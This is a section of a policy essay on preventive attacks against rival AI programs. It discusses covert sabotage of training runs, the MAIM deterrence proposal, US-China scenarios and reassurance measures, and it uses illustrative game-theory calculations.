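No state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but when a training run fails, its owners may not know whether it was attacked. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state that expects its sabotage to stay secret is very hard to deter by threatening to retaliate. However, attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

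A deniable attack is tempting only if it does enough damage to matter but not enough to reveal the attacker. If sabotage costs 0.01 and gains six months, it is worthwhile as long as the chance that it starts a conflict costing 0.5 is below 16 percent. If it gains only two weeks, the delay is worth about 0.007, which is less than the sabotage costs.

Threatening worse punishment doesn't help much. If an attack that causes a six-month delay has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, the punishment would have to lower the attacker's payoff by 1.6 to deter it, which is more than the total the two states divide in one period. Retaliating in kind is an even weaker deterrent. According to Mueller, a state that is losing the race might gladly accept a smaller loss to inflict a larger one on its rival.

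Defenders can instead try to make attacks fail, but Mueller notes that this deters an attacker only if trying is expensive. Missile strikes are always expensive, but some cyberattacks cost very little. If an untraced attempt costs 0.01 and would gain a year if it worked, it is worthwhile at any chance of success above about 6 percent.

Secrecy can also lead to war over an attack that never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps saboteurs go unnoticed. It also means that an ordinary failure can be mistaken for sabotage. Suppose saboteurs ruin 5 percent of a company's training runs and 20 percent of the rest fail on their own. Only about one failure in five would be sabotage, so a government that retaliated after every failure would be wrong about 80 percent of the time.

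Better methods for tracing attacks would reduce both dangers. Mueller considers them clearly desirable because they make sabotage riskier without threatening anyone who doesn't attempt it.

### Mutual sabotage as a strategy

MAIM, the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, relies on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centers to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

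The paper argues that a state could not protect itself from all these measures. Building a large data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and spies and hackers could still get in afterward.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In this argument, the United States is the leader and China is the possible attacker, though the logic could apply to any pair of rivals.

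1. China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore attacks, and sets American AI back by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70 percent, and each of the other two about 60 percent if the ones before it hold, so the chance that all three hold is roughly 25 percent. On the same estimates, there is a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, or about two failures of this kind for every three successes.

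The first premise is about what China's leaders believe, and many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese officials find no sense among them that a strategic defeat is approaching. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons supports the same doubt.

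Neither objection addresses the other fear behind MAIM, that the leading state might lose control of its AI. A nuclear arsenal would not protect China from that. But the danger could move China's leaders to attack only if they took it seriously.

China would also need to see what American developers were doing. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, all then at the RAND Corporation, doubted in a joint essay that intelligence about a rival's AI could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a data center and report only whether it complied, though they call this speculative. Delaney points out that spies may well find out what a company is building, but that predicting what an unprecedented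 technology will do is much harder.

**The decision to attack.** A gradual build-up gives China no obvious moment to act, because red lines are hard to draw when a rival advances in small steps. Delaney offers two answers in a survey of the debate that draws on a later reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. First, vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired. Second, China could show its limits by starting with minor attacks and escalating.

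The second answer has a weakness, because an attack works as a warning only if the victim notices it and knows who was responsible. China would therefore have to give up the secrecy that made minor sabotage attractive and accept the risk of retaliation from the first step.

According to Mazarr, the RAND essay argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders can answer that only the leading project matters, and that its computing power is still concentrated in a few places. This is a fair reply if the leader is well ahead of other American companies.

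China might also prefer to wait, because it could copy American advances or steal the models without any risk of war. This is probably the strongest objection as long as China stays less than a year behind.

An American government might dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff, or feel that it could not be seen to give in. It could move its AI work underground or spread it among many sites. Delaney thinks it would more likely negotiate, because the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving world dominance. A deal would be easier if China agreed to slow its own AI too, and China might well agree if it were frightened enough to attack.

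But a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hurry, because if it finishes its AI before its rival strikes, the AI may be able to prevent the strike. The RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so intensely that it could easily misread what it sees.

Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after any first strike, which made striking first pointless. In the model's terms, it made C enormous. MAIM needs C to stay low and attacks to stay effective, so it calls for data centers in remote places and an understanding that nobody will fortify them. The 1972 treaty limiting the superpowers' missile defenses is a precedent for choosing to stay vulnerable, but it preserved each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM preserves the ability to attack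 first. Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, and harden and disperse it in case the promise fails.

The threat behind MAIM is believable for attacks that are cheap and hard to trace, but much less so for attacks violent enough to stop a large project. Nobody has shown publicly that covert sabotage can reliably delay the leader by a year or more, though if it could, the strategy would be much stronger than its critics allow.

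### Data centers in recent wars

Armies have begun to attack data centers, but for reasons other than stopping a rival's AI development. Early in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center, according to Microsoft. Russia's aim was to disrupt a government it was trying to overthrow. Shortly before the attack, Ukraine had changed its law to let the government store data abroad, and it moved much of its data to foreign cloud services.

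There is no public evidence that any government has attacked a data center to hold back a rival's AI development. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf were retaliation, and the companies that build frontier models do most of their training elsewhere.

That could change quickly in a larger war. Mueller notes that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force it to give in. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. Most attacks on nuclear facilities came during wars that started over something else, and the first attack on a frontier AI project may well come during such a war too.

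## Stopping a rival's advance compared with protecting a lead

A state might attack a rival's AI program because it is behind and fears that the leader will soon be able to dominate it, or because it is ahead and wants to stop the follower from catching up. Most of the debate about sabotage concerns a trailing China and a leading United States. Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared the two motives in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judged war unlikely in either case, but more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

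In *Import AI 430*, Clark quotes four variables from a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well each method of prevention would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The first three correspond roughly to Δ, N and C. The model has no separate variable for the fourth, and assumes that a stronger state always demands more. Real leaders sometimes don't expect that of a rising rival. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because few British leaders thought the Americans would use their strength against Britain.

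According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a trailing state can hope to catch up. Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios for preventive war and still thought the probability low. *Demonstrating Restraint* places them at one extreme of the literature and MAIM's proponents at the other.

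### Three combined cases

The four differences between AI and a bomb program affect one another, so it helps to change several inputs together. The numbers below are illustrative, as in the baseline example, and δ is still 0.9.

| Case | Investing state's war payoff | Preventing state's war payoff | δΔ | C | Net gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even, gradual race | 0.3, rising to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.4 | −0.22 |
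| One developer is about to jump ahead | 0.3, rising to 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| A leader faces a weaker follower | 0.1, rising to 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

In the even race, gradual growth is enough to keep the peace, because the expected shift of 0.18 is less than even the baseline cost of 0.2. Shared commerce and the larger number of targets raise C to 0.4, so the expected shift would have to more than double before an attack made sense. Private funding makes little difference, because there is no credible threat for the companies to ignore.

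Once the gain arrives in a single jump, the same trade and the same number of targets no longer protect the investing state. A second and third developer close behind the first can still protect it. An attack is worthwhile only if it has a better than 74 percent chance (0.4/0.54) of stopping everyone who could make the jump. If it has a 90 percent chance of stopping each developer, it has an 81 percent chance of stopping two and a 73 percent chance of stopping three, so a rival would attack two developers but not three.

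**The weaker follower.** Growth is as gradual as in the even race, but the leader attacks because it loses so little by doing so. The follower has few data centers to hit, sells the leader little that it needs, and can't do much damage in return. The follower may also take a long time to rebuild. If the attack held it back for three years instead of one, the delay would be worth 0.49, nearly five times what the leader would lose by attacking.

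Private funding matters most in this last case. If the program costs 0.05 and earns nothing, the leader can deter it with a detection probability of 0.72. If the program also earns revenue of 0.15, which would be lost in an attack, the required probability rises to 0.84. In the jump case, the same revenue raises it only from 0.91 to 0.93, because the gain in power is so much larger than the revenue. A leader might therefore be able to deter a weak rival's government program but not a commercial one of the same size.

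### Why a leader might attack more readily

The model supports Burdette and Demelash's ranking mainly through C. A state that already had AGI and had put it to military use could expect to win with smaller losses and to block more of the retaliation. It would also know what the technology could do, whereas a trailing state has to risk war over a forecast that its leaders may dismiss as science fiction.

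The nuclear record gives this ranking some support. Israel, the only state in its region believed to have nuclear weapons, carried out both of the peacetime raids in Fuhrmann and Kreps's list. But the United States, the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building a bomb. The monopoly did not make C small, because the United States had few bombs and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The United States also thought it had more time, because American intelligence expected the first Soviet test several years later than it came.

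A leader could also pay the follower to stop. In the third case, the follower would gain 0.18 from its program and spend 0.05 on it, so it would want at least 0.13 to stop. Paying that would leave the leader 0.05 better off than doing nothing, while attacking would leave it 0.08 better off. Payment is better once C exceeds 0.13, so even a modest ability to retaliate might get a weak state a deal instead of an attack.

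China is not a weak follower. Its nuclear forces and its trade with America would put C closer to the 0.4 of the first two cases, so the United States would not gain by attacking to prevent gradual Chinese progress. The third case better describes a superpower with AGI and a smaller country that has no nuclear weapons. It would describe the United States and China only if AI had first made Chinese retaliation much less dangerous, which Fearon doubts will happen.

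A sudden Chinese breakthrough would reverse the usual roles in the model's jump case. Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, has written that if China were close to reaching AGI first, Washington should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. The United States would then be attacking to keep from falling behind, and it would face the full consequences of fighting a nuclear power.

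The two motives for attack can also reinforce each other. Suppose a trailing state could attack and delay the leader by five years, but would lose 0.4 by doing so. If the trailing state expects to catch up one year after the leader succeeds, the attack saves it only one year of concessions, worth 0.18. If it expects the leader to bomb any program that tries to catch up, the concessions will last as long as the monopoly, and the delay is worth 0.74. So a leader that seems willing to defend a monopoly by force gives its rivals a reason to attack before it gains that monopoly.

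### Copying the leader

For now, following closely and copying is a safer choice for a trailing state. Delaney points out that superintelligence is not a threshold that makes a country supreme if it gets there a week before its rival. The gap in capabilities matters more, and China is unlikely to lose its great-power status if its AI stays nearly as good as America's.

If China matched each American advance after six months, roughly its current lag, it would lose only 0.27 from an advantage worth 0.54 over a full year. Even the jump case would then no longer justify an attack in which China would lose 0.4. With the largest possible jump, from 0.3 to the whole pie, China would lose 0.315. Waiting is therefore better however large the American gain, unless the United States could use those six months to take something permanently.

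Some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead short. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, as one would expect if its government were content to follow.

However, a leader with a monopoly would want to stop a close follower. Each month that copying cuts from China's lag makes China less afraid, but it also reduces what the United States can expect to gain from being first. Copying also depends partly on weak security. American companies have good reasons to protect their models from criminals and spies, but if they fully succeeded, China would lose one of its main reasons to wait. Washington could soften this effect by letting Chinese customers buy access to the models, though that would give up some of the advantage that better security was meant to protect.

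### What leaders believe

All these calculations depend on the power shift that leaders expect, and leaders may be wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack if it feared its rival was about to use AI to do so. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that such a government could feel an "imperative to strike first".

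Suppose two states are in the even race, but one wrongly suspects that the other is about to jump ahead. With C at 0.4, the suspicious state attacks if it thinks the chance of a jump is above 61 percent. The other state knows that no jump is coming and may see no reason to reassure its rival.

A government's denials might not help much, because its rival may not distinguish the state from its companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. The analysts consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. If they see today's models the same way, a company's breakthrough could alarm Beijing even if the Pentagon had no access to it.

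Mistaken beliefs, Fearon's other explanation for war, could also cause a war without any expected power shift. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often badly wrong. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing the other had already broken into its systems. In the even race, the two states' war payoffs total 0.6. If each overestimated its own by more than 0.2, the total would exceed 1, and no division of the pie could satisfy both.

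Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories, because armies adapt to each other so quickly. It adds that AGI would face many of the problems that already make decisive wins rare in wars between great powers. It concludes that preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely if policymakers share this view.

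Clark observes that leaders who become "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will change everything, are more likely to consider an attack. Even so, it seems better for advisers to tell leaders about AGI early, and to include the reasons for doubting that it would defeat a nuclear deterrent. A leader who ignored AI for years and then changed his mind during a crisis would have less time to look for alternatives, and an indifferent government is also unlikely to prepare for AI that escapes human control.

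### Long uncertainty or fast progress

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time will be the "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's abilities or intentions. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. Both sides would learn sooner what the technology can do, and AGI might help them predict each other's behavior and avoid misunderstandings.

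Brundage thinks the speed is the problem. Competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and to make cyberwarfare and biological weapons much easier.

Their disagreement is partly about how long the dangerous period lasts and how high the risk is each year. If a slow race lasted ten years, with a 2 percent chance of war each year, the total risk would be about 18 percent. At the same annual risk, a three-year race would have a total risk of about 6 percent. But if haste raised the annual risk above about 6.5 percent, the shorter race would be more dangerous.

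There are good reasons to expect the annual risk to rise. In the endless five-step game, faster steps alone turned peace into an attack. A government also needs time to learn from what it sees, and if a year's progress happens in a month, its intelligence reports may be out of date before anyone acts on them.

Kreps argues more convincingly for transparency than for speed, and competition tends to make the two incompatible, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's study suggest. A slower race in which governments shared test results would reduce the ambiguity.

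### A danger that both states share

The basic model treats AI as a way to take a larger share of a fixed total. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a similar conflict between the United States and China, modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of game, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would do better if they cooperated. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds growing risks that affect both countries, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended.

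Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Whether they are right depends on how large the shared danger is compared with the gain from winning.

Suppose that in each of the three cases, a finished program might cause a disaster that leaves both states with nothing in the second period. In the even race, an investing state that expects no attack would give up its program if it thought the chance of disaster was above 29 percent. In the jump case, it would continue until the chance reached about 60 percent, because it would gain much more from success. Fear of a shared disaster is therefore least likely to stop a state that thinks it is about to win.

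The same fear can make the other state attack. In the even race, a preventing state would tolerate its rival's program, but it would attack if it put the chance of disaster above 49 percent. If both governments believed the risk was that high, the investing state would already have stopped. War becomes likely if they disagree, for example if the investing state puts the risk at 10 percent and the preventing state puts it at 60. Joint research on whether AI can escape human control could prevent such a war, even if it didn't reduce either side's ambitions.

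### Making an attack harder and restraint easier to believe

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Burdette and Demelash similarly suggest spreading AI work over many well-protected data centers, so that no single site is essential.

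Both measures help in the jump case. An attack with less than a 74 percent chance of success is not worthwhile, and good countermeasures would also reduce Δ. But protection has a drawback if only the leader has it. If the United States no longer feared retaliation against its data centers, it would lose less by attacking someone else's, so its C would fall toward 0.1, the value in the third case. A rival that understood this might try to attack before the protection was finished. It would be safer for both countries to build it at about the same time.

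A leader can also try to convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival (*Demonstrating Restraint* calls such threats "trampling"). In the jump case, a rival would not attack if it thought there was at least a 26 percent chance of such restraint, assuming restraint would spare it the whole loss. The reassurance does not have to last forever, because the rival may expect to catch up.

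The paper describes two ways to reassure a rival. A costly signal is an action that a state with aggressive plans would have to give up too much to take. A foreclosure guarantee makes it difficult or impossible for a state to trample on its rivals. One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. A rival would still have to believe that nobody had trained a secret version without that rule.

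Public promises are easier to make, but they face what the paper calls the power shift problem. A leader who breaks a promise may damage his reputation, perhaps by 0.1 in the model's terms, but in the jump case he could gain 0.6. An aggressive government would therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one and wait for a chance to break it. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

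The type shift problem is that intentions change. The president who makes the promise may have left office before AGI arrives, and one who does not want to dominate other countries today might want to once it became easy. No government has held that much power, so a rival has little evidence about how any of them would behave. The best time to offer guarantees is therefore before the leading country has its advantage, while it still has something to fear from its rivals and they can still check what it is doing.

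### What crisis exercises can show

No state has yet faced this decision, so researchers study it through role-playing exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in which participants discussed an AI crisis and recommended what the US president should do. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's claim that belief in a first-mover advantage makes an attack more likely.

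Exercises like this can show which arguments influence people and which options they overlook, but not how likely war is. Even if none of six groups had recommended an attack, the true rate of such recommendations could be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The players also know that nobody will retaliate, and Americans guessing how Beijing would respond may all make the same mistake.

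Games with players from both countries can at least expose such mistakes. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A government that hoped to reassure China about AI could test its signals in the same way before relying on them in a crisis.
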